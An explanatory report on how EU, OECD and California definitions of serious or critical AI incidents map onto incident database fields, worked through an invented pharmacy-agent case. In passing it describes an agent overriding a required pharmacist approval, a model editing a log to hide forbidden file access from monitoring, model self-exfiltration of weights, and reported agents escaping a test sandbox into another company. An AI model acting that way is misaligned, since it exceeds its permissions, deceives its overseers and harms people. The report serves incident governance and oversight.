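# Mapping legal definitions of frontier AI incidents onto incident database fields

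## What is a reportable AI incident, and what does an incident database record?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system helps cause harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a widely borrowed definition in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). It covers any event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, "directly or indirectly", to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment.

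Governments and researchers collect such events for different purposes. An event is reportable if a law requires a company to report it to a public authority. The EU AI Act requires AI developers to report "serious incidents", and SB 53, a 2025 California statute on the most advanced models, requires them to report "critical safety incidents". There are also public databases of AI incidents that anyone can browse. The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) work mainly from news articles that people submit, along with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) takes in clusters of news articles about the same event, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

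### A trigger and a description

A legal definition of a reportable event sets the conditions under which a named company must notify a named authority by a deadline. If an event doesn't meet them, the company has no duty to report it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) calls the EU's defined term the "operative trigger" for reporting, with deadlines of two to fifteen days depending on the harm. Slides from a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (NIST, 2026), similarly describe incident reporting as a formal notification after the event, within a defined window, that typically goes one way, from industry to the authority.

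A database entry consists of fields, each of which holds one kind of information, such as the type of harm. The schema is the full set of fields and the values each may take. A coder reads the evidence about an event and chooses a value for each field, which is called coding. These choices affect how events are later counted and compared, but they don't require the company to do anything.

An invented example illustrates the difference. A company called Tessel trains a language model and sells access to it. Brightwater, a pharmacy chain, builds an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) on that model and lets it process repeat prescriptions, with the instruction that a pharmacist must approve any change of dose. On 3 March the agent doubles a customer's dose of a blood thinner without asking a pharmacist. The customer takes the tablets and spends nine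 days in hospital with internal bleeding. On 20 March a local newspaper reports that an AI agent at Brightwater doubled the dose and that no pharmacist looked at it. The reporter has never heard of Tessel and has not seen the agent's instructions.

An equally invented law obliges a developer to notify the national AI authority, within 15 days of learning of it, about any event in which

1. an AI model that the developer trained
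2. took an action outside its instructions,
3. and that action led, directly or indirectly,
4. to the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health.

Each numbered line is a legal element, meaning one condition in a legal definition that a reader can judge true, false or unknown on its own. The law requires all four, so the event is reportable if all four are true and not reportable if any is false. Otherwise, the question remains open. Where a law offers alternatives, as the fourth line does with death and serious harm, the element is true if any alternative is true and false only if all of them are false.

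With Brightwater's logs, Tessel's staff could mark all four elements true, and Tessel would have to report the event. A newspaper reader can mark only the third and fourth true. The first and second stay unknown because the published coverage doesn't show whose model it was, or whether the agent overstepped its instructions or followed badly written ones. The public evidence is therefore not enough to decide whether the event is reportable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases hold only what people have reported publicly or submitted voluntarily, while developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems.

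Now the database record. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, proposed a schema for the OECD. They began with 88 candidate criteria from four existing schemes, kept 29 and made seven of those mandatory. Here are nine of the 29, as a coder might fill them in from the newspaper alone:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Title | Pharmacy agent doubles customer's dose of blood thinner |
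| Date of first known occurrence | 3 March |
| Organisation(s) that developed and/or deployed the system | Brightwater |
| How the system relates to the incident | Direct cause |
| Severity | Serious incident |
| Harm type | Physical |
| Quantification of harm | Injury; one person |
| Affected stakeholder | Consumer |
| Maximum autonomy level | High-action autonomy (human out of the loop) |

The record is good, but it doesn't show whether anyone had to notify the authority. Tessel's lawyer has to decide whether four conditions hold for one company, while the coder chooses the permitted value that best fits the event and can find one for most fields. The lawyer doesn't need the title or the type of stakeholder. The schema has no separate field for the agent's instructions, so a coder who knew them would have to put them in a free-text field such as the description, where they are harder to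 compare across events.

Carrying information from one scheme to the other requires a crosswalk, a table that shows which categories in the two schemes correspond and how closely. For the invented law, it would look like this.

| Part of the law | Nearest field | How close |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the model | Organisation(s) that developed and/or deployed the system | Partial: one field holds both roles |
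| The action lay outside the instructions | Maximum autonomy level | Loose: the level describes how much freedom the system had, not whether it exceeded it |
| The action led to the harm | How the system relates to the incident | Close: "direct cause" and "contributing factor" both fit |
| Death or serious harm to health | Harm type, severity and quantification, read together | Partial: "physical" and "injury" cover a bruise as well as a haemorrhage |
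| The 15 days run from when the developer learns of it | None | No match: the date field holds the day of the event |

The third column matters most where the two schemes share a term. "Serious incident" is both a value in the OECD's severity field and a legal category in the EU AI Act, but the definitions differ. Under Perset and Aranda's definition, a breach of rights makes an incident serious only if the breach itself is serious. The Act's definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, in the text as of May 2026, covers "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" without requiring the infringement to be serious. On a plain reading, a coder who treated the two as equivalent would miss some events that the Act covers.

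Both schemes also need a rule for where one event stops and the next begins. If the agent had doubled the doses of forty customers in a week, the rule would determine whether that was one incident or forty. *Whose Risks Count* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclose, follows the AIID in counting one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, including any later investigations, lawsuits or recalls. It uses a language model to group the records, with instructions to keep them separate when in doubt, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate but a wrong merge erases an incident. That approach suits a researcher who wants to count incidents. For a company, the rule could determine how many notifications it must send, and Sidhu and colleagues list where to divide events among the field's open problems.

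### Harm, near miss and hazard

The customer in hospital is a case of actual harm. If the pharmacist had noticed the doubled dose and held the tablets back, it would have been a near miss, in which something went wrong that could foreseeably have injured a person but nobody was harmed. If the agent had never altered a dose, but Brightwater had, through an oversight, given it the power to do so without approval, that would be a hazard in the ordinary sense, a circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm.

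Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether they include near misses and potential harm. Perset and Aranda call actual harm an incident and potential harm a hazard, and they count near misses as hazards. The AI Incident Database (AIID) uses a single definition that covers "an alleged harm or near harm event", so it would record a near miss as an incident. Because the harm need only be alleged, the AIID's editors can admit an event before the harm is proved. Legal definitions also differ. Sidhu and colleagues read the EU definition as resting primarily on harm that has occurred, while one clause of California's covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, whether or not harm follows.

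Whether an event is a near miss also depends on which outcome counts as the incident. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary guidance on AI agents that escape their operators' control. Its central term, put more plainly as "control incident", covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the developer. A control near-miss, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, is an event that fell short of this but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Under this guidance, Brightwater's agent arguably caused a control incident when it bypassed the pharmacist, even if the customer never received a tablet. Someone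 who counts only injuries as incidents would code the same event as a near miss.

Some other industries already pay attention to near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives two examples: international civil aviation rules require near misses to be investigated under a no-blame principle, and the Basel II banking framework treats near-miss data as an input to risk management. Hoefer argues for doing the same with AI because a run of near misses can reveal what almost fails repeatedly, whereas an accident reveals what failed once. However, Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider reporting duty may burden both the companies that report and the authorities that receive the reports, particularly if officials have to review each one by hand. They also record the reply that harms which look trivial individually can be severe in aggregate.

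### Developers, deployers, users and frontier models

Tessel is the developer because it trained the model, and Brightwater is the deployer because it used the model in its business. A user is anyone who operates the resulting product, such as a shop assistant at a terminal or a customer with an app. The person harmed may be none of these. For example, the customer with the blood thinner may not have known that an agent existed.

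The law defines these roles somewhat differently from everyday usage. The EU AI Act uses "provider" for what most people would call a developer, meaning a body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is not a deployer. On this wording, Brightwater is probably both the provider and the deployer of its agent, because it built the agent and put it into service for its own use, while Tessel remains the provider of the underlying model. A developer that uses its own model inside the company, which is called internal use, also has both roles, and journalists may be unable to see incidents there. Because reporting duties depend on these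 roles, the single OECD field for organisations that "developed and/or deployed" a system omits a distinction needed to apply the law. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists who submits and who receives reports among seven design choices that any reporting system has to make.

Some of the newer laws apply only to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Capability is hard to define in a statute, and California's legislature used the amount of computation as a stand-in. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises SB 53 as defining a frontier model as a foundation model (a broad model that can serve many purposes) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A processor performing a thousand trillion operations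 per second would need over 3,000 years to do that many. Based on third-party estimates, Schwab and colleagues place even the models of Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada below the threshold. Tessel could owe California a report only if its model were above the threshold, but the AIID's editors could record the pharmacy event either way.

### Why join the two

The simplest reason to map legal definitions onto database fields is to count legally significant incidents. The AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to figures Schwab and colleagues take from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. They caution that such monitors indicate a rising pattern but do not give a complete picture. The totals also do not show how many of those events would have triggered any law, because the AIID's definition includes injuries, near harms and allegations.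 If coders judged the legal elements for each event, they could count the legally significant ones and report how many remained undecided.

A joined record would also let outsiders check the reporting duties against what the public already knows. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's law with the EU's, in which Gomez and others found that California's law has no duty to report near misses and no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. Whether such gaps matter in practice depends partly on how often such events occur, which a database can help to show. This check is limited because the absence of an incident from the public record proves little. Hoefer adds that a candid report to an authority could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when, which gives companies a motive to write less detailed reports.

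Gomez and others found no direct EU counterpart for California's "critical safety incident", or for "catastrophic risk", a term that part of its definition relies on, so the totals of reports under the two laws would not be comparable. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law and that three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. According to *Name it to tame it*, the OECD hopes that common definitions will give regulators in different jurisdictions the same reference points while each keeps control over the scope of its own rules. Perset and colleagues urge governments to align their reporting before the national schemes are in place, because they expect later alignment to be costly and inefficient. Practitioners also seem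 to want more consistent reporting. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the recommendations from NIST's May 2026 workshop, which drew more than 400 participants, included common formats for incident reports and consistent terms for classifying them.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that several ways of classifying incidents can coexist in one database because each answers a different question. But conflicting legal definitions cause friction, since a definition determines what a company must do, and they eventually have to be reconciled. A crosswalk can show legislators where the definitions differ, but it cannot reconcile them.

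## What counts as a serious incident under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident" in two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. Some of these systems are products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, or safety components of those products. Others are used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, biometric identification and running critical infrastructure. Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Both duties rely on the definition in Article 3(49), which mentions only AI systems, not models.

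### The definition, element by element

Article 3(49) covers "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four outcomes. Laid out like the invented law that applied to Tessel, it requires that

1. an AI system had an incident or malfunctioned,
2. and this led, directly or indirectly,
3. to at least one of the following:
   - (a) a person died or suffered serious harm to their health;
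   - (b) critical infrastructure suffered a serious and irreversible disruption;
   - (c) somebody infringed obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
   - (d) property or the environment suffered serious harm.

The first two elements are broad, so whether an event qualifies depends mostly on its outcome. Judging the outcome requires interpreting the words "serious", "irreversible" and "infringement", which the facts alone cannot settle. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the definition's undefined or vague terms. The most detailed official reading is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers only high-risk systems.

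The Act does not define "incident". The Commission describes one as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as specified in the technical documentation. It advises against drawing a strict line between the two. Its examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime, so the first element, an incident or malfunction, will rarely exclude an event in which an AI system did something wrong.

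The Commission treats an incident as the cause of a harm if there is a reasonable likelihood that the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without the incident. Secondary effects count, as when a system misreads a medical image, a physician relies on the reading and the patient suffers. However, the Commission would exclude harm that stems from unexpected use or unexpected errors by the people operating the system. Brightwater's doubled dose passes this test because the customer would not have bled without it. If the agent had proposed the correct dose and a pharmacist had mistyped it, the event would probably fail the test.

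**Death or serious harm to health.** The Commission adapted its list of health harms from guidance on medical devices. The list includes life-threatening illness, temporary impairment of a body function, serious psychological disease and any condition that requires hospitalisation, so the nine days Brightwater's customer spent in hospital would be enough. This threshold is fairly low, and a coder can often use a news report to check whether an incident meets it.

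**Disruption of critical infrastructure.** Outcome (b) is true only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. Suppose an AI system that balances an electricity grid fails and a city loses power for three days. The Commission treats a disruption as serious if, for example, it might threaten life by cutting off basic supplies, so this one probably qualifies. But engineers restored the power, so the disruption was reversible and outcome (b) is false. It would be true if the failure had also destroyed a substation that takes years to replace, or corrupted records that nobody can reliably reconstruct. If a patient on a home ventilator died during the blackout, outcome (a) would be true whether or not the disruption was irreversible.

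**Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.** To apply this clause, a coder has to identify an obligation in EU law, decide that it is meant to protect a fundamental right, and decide that somebody broke it, perhaps years before a court rules. The clause lacks the word "serious", but the Commission reasons that Article 73 applies only to serious incidents, so it would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". It gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender.

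This reading moves the Act closer to the OECD definition, but the scale requirement comes from the Commission, not Article 3(49). The reading is also hard to reconcile with another example in the same draft, in which a system wrongly marks one person as unreliable and a lender refuses them a loan. The Commission uses that example to illustrate indirect causation, but if outcome (c) needs many victims, it is unclear which outcome one refused loan could satisfy.

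**Serious harm to property or the environment.** The Commission considers damage to property serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose. The cost is not decisive but should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. Read literally, this would make the loss of one €600 phone a serious incident, since the threshold would be €30. The Commission also says that seriousness should generally reflect the scale and monetary value of the harm, which presumably excludes the phone, but it sets no minimum sum. For the environment, it borrows criteria from EU environmental law, namely the prior condition of the area and the duration, extent and reversibility of the damage, but gives no figures for these either.

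### Who reports, to whom and by when

The EU AI Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) of the member state where the incident occurred. The provider must report immediately after it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

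The 15-day reporting limit falls to ten days if a person has died, and to two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. According to the Commission, Article 73 applies to a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident. An incident involving a discriminatory recruitment tool used in four member states could therefore have to be reported within two days instead of 15.

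A provider that lacks some of the facts can file an incomplete report and add to it later. The Commission wants an initial report within two days even if nobody yet knows whether a disruption is irreversible. Some reports will therefore concern events that turn out not to be serious incidents, so a count of reports would overstate the number of incidents.

Deployers must inform the provider immediately, which the Commission takes to mean within 24 hours, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If a deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duties. The provider must also investigate the incident, and it must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority must report the incident to the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification.

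Several exceptions narrow the duty:

- Providers of medical devices with AI report only outcome (c) under the Act. If Brightwater's agent counted as a medical device, the injury itself would not be reportable under Article 73.
- Providers of listed high-risk systems also report only outcome (c) if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting. The Commission applies this to AI in electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure, and to parts of finance.
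- Cars, aircraft and some other products have their own safety regimes, and Article 73 does not cover the AI inside them.

As a result, Article 73 would exempt many of the events that outcome (b) describes. In the blackout example, neither the destroyed substation nor the patient's death would be reportable under Article 73, although other laws might require a notification. A report would be due if, as in one of the Commission's examples, the system had cut power to poor districts because it used a stand-in for household income. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission says some disruptions reported under EU cybersecurity law should also count as serious incidents. This is consistent with the exemption only if an event can be a serious incident without being reportable under Article 73. A coder would therefore need one field for whether an event meets the definition and another for whether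 it must be reported under Article 73.

### The form for high-risk systems

With the draft guidance the Commission published a form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), version 1.0.0. Its first section asks for administrative information:

- the receiving authority and its reference number for the incident;
- the date of the report;
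- the start and end dates of the incident;
- the date and time of detection;
- the date on which the manufacturer became aware that the incident was reportable;
- the type of report (initial, follow-up, combined initial and final, or final).

The form's other sections cover the category of the system, a description of the incident, remedial action and a preliminary analysis, according to BABL AI's *EU Commission Seeks Feedback on Draft Guidance for AI Incident Reporting*. BABL AI notes that the form resembles those in other EU regimes, including the one for medical devices, which may be why it uses "manufacturer" where the Act uses "provider".

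A company may detect that a system failed weeks before it concludes that the law requires a report. Because the date it became aware that the incident was reportable is recorded separately, an authority can see how long the company took to reach that conclusion.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Under Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". They must report without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

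The Commission acknowledges in its draft that Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only in relation to AI systems. It refers model providers to the Code of Practice and to separate guidelines on how the Commission applies the term to them. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to cases in which "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", which suggests that events during training or internal use can qualify, before any customer has access to the model.

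The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is one chapter of a voluntary code that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. It requires signatories to look for serious incidents beyond their own logs, in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. An AIID entry could therefore alert a company to an event it has to report.

Commitment 9 of the Code sets reporting deadlines that depend on the outcome. They start when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, whereas the Article 73 limit starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A signatory must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the outcome.

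| Outcome | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including copied model weights | Not a separate outcome | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

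The cybersecurity row has no counterpart in Article 3(49). The Code includes in this row "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The term applies when an unauthorised person or the model itself transfers the weights out of secure storage, or merely accesses them there.

If an intruder copies the weights of a Tessel model that carries systemic risk and no further harm follows, it is doubtful that any of the four outcomes has occurred, because nobody has died, no infrastructure has stopped and Tessel's own copy still works. Yet the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious breach of this kind. The better reading seems to be that they have agreed to report the breach itself, because the Code lists it as an outcome beside death and serious harm, and the separate deadline would have little use if the breach mattered only once another outcome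 had followed. A company could still argue that theft alone does not count, because the Code's glossary says that the Act's definitions prevail over competing readings. Database coders should record a copied model separately from the four outcomes, because a provider that has not signed the Code could still rely on the Act's narrower text.

After the initial report, a signatory sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident is resolved once the signatory has rectified the harm, where possible, and has assessed and mitigated the related systemic risks. A signatory may combine several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the first of them, so here too the number of reports may differ from the number of incidents. Signatories keep the records for at least five years.

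The Code does not require companies to report a near miss by itself, but the AI Office can still learn of one in two ways. A company's full report on a serious incident must describe any patterns from its monitoring that are connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. And if a near miss materially undermines the case in a company's Model Report that the model's risks are acceptable, the company must update the report and give the AI Office access to the new version.

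### How the two forms compare

The Commission published a separate template for model providers on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), its fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires. The Code lists nine items, and the initial report must cover the first seven:

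1. the start and end dates of the incident, or approximations;
2. the harm and the victim or affected group;
3. the chain of events;
4. the model involved;
5. the material that shows the model's involvement;
6. the company's response, actual or planned;
7. any action that the company recommends to the authorities;
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs, and any safeguards that failed or that somebody circumvented;
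9. connected patterns, including near misses.

| Information | Form for high-risk systems | Items for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Names the national authority and its reference number | No item; the AI Office is the standing recipient |
| Date of the event | Start and end dates | Start and end dates, or approximations |
| When the company knew | Detection date and date of awareness of reportability | No item |
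| Stage of the report | Initial, follow-up, combined or final | No item |
| The AI involved | Section on the system's category | The model, and material on its involvement |
| Harm and victims | Within the description of the incident | Own item |
| Causes | Preliminary analysis | Chain of events and root cause analysis |
| Response | Remedial action | Response, and recommendations to authorities |
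| Near misses | No section of their own | Within the item on patterns |

The form for high-risk systems covers the history of the report in more detail than the nine items for models, which cover causes in more detail. The nine items do not include the date the company became aware of the incident, so an official cannot tell from them alone whether it met its deadline. The law firm act legal remarks in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that, given the staged deadlines, one would expect the model template to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The nine items also do not include which legal outcome the event satisfies, so an official has to infer it from the description of the harm. A coder working from a newspaper article has to make much the same inference with less evidence.

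### The position in December 2026

The examples above come from the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025. On 30 May 2026, the Commission's consultation page, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), still offered the guidance for download as a draft. The law firm Latham & Watkins had expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. A final text may have followed since May, so anyone who codes incidents by the Commission's reading should record the version used.

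Article 73 has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections contain the classification of high-risk systems and the main duties attached to them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the Omnibus did not postpone it.

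The Article 73 reporting duty probably binds very few companies so far. It covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that make a system high-risk. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III starts to apply, unless the design of those systems changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, these provisions exclude almost every system in use in December 2026 from Article 73 for now. The opposite view is that Article 73 already applies, because the legislators left it off the list of postponed provisions and a provider can already tell from the text of the Act which systems will count as high-risk. The recital that explains the delay mentions missing standards and late national authorities but not incident reporting. A careful provider might report anyway, but it would be unwise to treat a lack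 of Article 73 reports in late 2026 as evidence that few serious incidents occurred.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Once Article 73 has practical effect, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office instead of a national authority, and so will providers of high-risk AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI for critical infrastructure.

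Model providers have no comparable delay. Their duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the Commission could enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). By December 2026, a provider of a model with systemic risk therefore had to report serious incidents, and the Commission could enforce that duty. A provider that has not signed the Code has the same statutory duty but must show the Commission other adequate means of complying. The Code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, while Article 55 requires only that providers report "without undue delay".

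### Who can read the reports

The public generally cannot see the incident reports that companies file under the EU AI Act (2024). Article 55(3) requires authorities to apply Article 78's confidentiality rules to everything they obtain under that article, including trade secrets. Those rules also bind the national authorities that receive Article 73 reports, and neither reporting article requires an authority to publish what companies file. As act legal notes, the Commission says that a report from a model provider is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies somewhat more willing to report.

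An incident can still become public if the company discloses it or journalists find it independently. The AI Office must also publish its decisions on non-compliance and binding commitments for the AI systems it supervises. It must name the parties and give the main content of each decision, while protecting confidential information. An incident that led to such a decision could then enter a public database, perhaps long after the authority received the report.

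## What counts as a critical safety incident in California?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). A critical safety incident must involve a frontier model, whereas the EU's "serious incident" can involve any AI system. Three of the four clauses in California's definition also require that someone has already been harmed.

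The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. The operation count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and other material changes, so an older model can cross the threshold through further training. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents regardless of their revenue, although revenue affects the penalty.

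### The four clauses

Section 22757.11(d) of the state's Business and Professions Code contains the definition. An event qualifies if it meets every element of any one clause.

| Clause | What must have happened | What must have followed |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Model weights | Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| (2) Catastrophic risk | A catastrophic risk materialised | Harm |
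| (3) Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| (4) Deception | A frontier model deceived its developer, under the conditions listed below | Nothing |

The weights clause covers the theft of a model only if the theft leads to death or physical injury. If an intruder copied the weights of a Tessel model and nobody was hurt, the theft would be reportable under the EU's Code of Practice but not under SB 53. An injury could come months later. For instance, a buyer of the stolen copy might remove its safeguards and use it to plan a poisoning, and Tessel might never connect the poisoning to the theft.

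Clauses (1) and (3) set a low threshold for harm to people. They require "bodily injury", without the word "serious", so a broken finger is enough in principle. The EU, by contrast, requires serious harm to a person's health.

The loss-of-control clause is harder to apply because the act does not define "loss of control". Even if Tessel used enough computation to make its model a frontier model, it is unclear whether anybody lost control of it. The doubled dose injured Brightwater's customer, but Brightwater lost control of one prescription and could have switched the agent off that afternoon. Tessel's control over the model never changed.

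The text gives some support to both answers. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which suggests that a user's control matters too. Tessel's lawyer would reply that the legislature left those words out of the loss-of-control clause. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the hearing of 11 September, describes loss of control as models operating harmfully "without the direct control of a human overseer". That description fits the pharmacy, and courts must construe the act liberally. The wider reading seems slightly stronger, but the question is not settled. A coder should mark the element unknown and note which reading would make it true.

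On either reading, the clause does not cover a loss of control that injures nobody. That is why state officials said SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the technology company Hugging Face (Mission Local, September 2026).

The deception clause needs no injury, but it has five conditions:

1. the model used deceptive techniques;
2. it used them against its developer;
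3. it did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
4. this happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour;
5. the manner in which it happened demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Suppose Tessel's programmers use the company's own model to write software. The model opens a file it has no permission to read, then edits a log so that the monitoring tool doesn't show the access. The first two conditions hold, and so does the fourth, because nobody was testing the model for deception. The third probably holds, although "to subvert" implies a purpose, and a model's purpose is hard to establish.

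Most events of this kind will probably not meet the fifth condition. Tessel would have to conclude that the edited log shows a "materially increased" risk of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The act doesn't say what baseline to measure the increase against or how large it must be to count as material. Tessel makes this judgement itself, and if it decides that the risk has not materially increased, officials may never learn of the event.

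The exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception clause, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads it more broadly, saying the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its models escaped. That evaluation measured how well the models could hack. If a model deceived its developer during a hacking test, the exclusion would not obviously apply.

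### Catastrophic risk

Clauses (2) and (4) rely on the term "catastrophic risk", which has elements of its own. It is a foreseeable and material risk that

1. a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model,
2. will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property damage or losses of more than $1 billion,
3. in a single incident
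4. in which the model does at least one of the following:
   - (a) it gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
   - (b) without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
   - (c) it evades the control of its developer or user.

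A large number of victims is therefore not enough to meet the definition. If a chatbot gave wrong advice about medicines and sixty patients in different cities died over a year, the deaths would almost certainly fall outside it, because bad advice is not on the list of conduct and sixty separate deaths are hardly a single incident. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through a cyberattack that cost $2 billion, the attack would fall outside (b) because the gang supervised the model. The same attack would count if the model had carried it out unsupervised.

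In the act, help with a weapon is one kind of conduct, and it counts only if the risk also reaches the required scale. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) misreports this by listing chemical or biological weapons as an alternative to mass deaths or billion-dollar losses.

The legislature excluded several risks from the definition:

- risks from information that people could find in substantially similar form elsewhere, other than from a foundation model;
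- risks from lawful activity of the federal government;
- harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it.

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage either, although "property" includes intangible property. The exclusion for public information reflects advice from a working group on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom convened. According to the committee's analysis, the group urged policymakers to focus on the risks that foundation models add to those of earlier technologies, such as search engines.

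Clause (2) covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", but the act does not settle whether the harm itself must exceed the thresholds. Suppose a model helps somebody make a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds, but the release kills twelve. On the narrower reading, the risk never materialised, because it was by definition a risk of more than 50 casualties. On the wider reading, the weapon was the danger and the twelve deaths resulted from it, so they count. The narrower reading follows the words more closely. A coder should record the number of dead as well as the judgement on whether the incident qualifies, so that others can apply the wider reading later.

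### A second definition in the same act

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition in the Business and Professions Code governs reporting. The definition in section 1107 of the Labor Code governs the act's whistleblower protections and differs in two ways. It applies to all foundation models, including those below the computation threshold, and its weights clause also covers theft or tampering that results in damage to or loss of property.

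This wider definition determines which employees the whistleblower rules protect, but it does not widen what a company must report. The rules protect a "covered employee", meaning somebody responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If thieves stole Tessel's weights and used them to empty bank accounts without hurting anybody, Tessel would not have to report the theft under clause (1). The employee whose job is to prevent such thefts would still be a covered employee.

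If a company hides an incident, covered employees may report the violation of the act's reporting rules to the Attorney General. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the act's whistleblower protections apply because those rules are legally binding.

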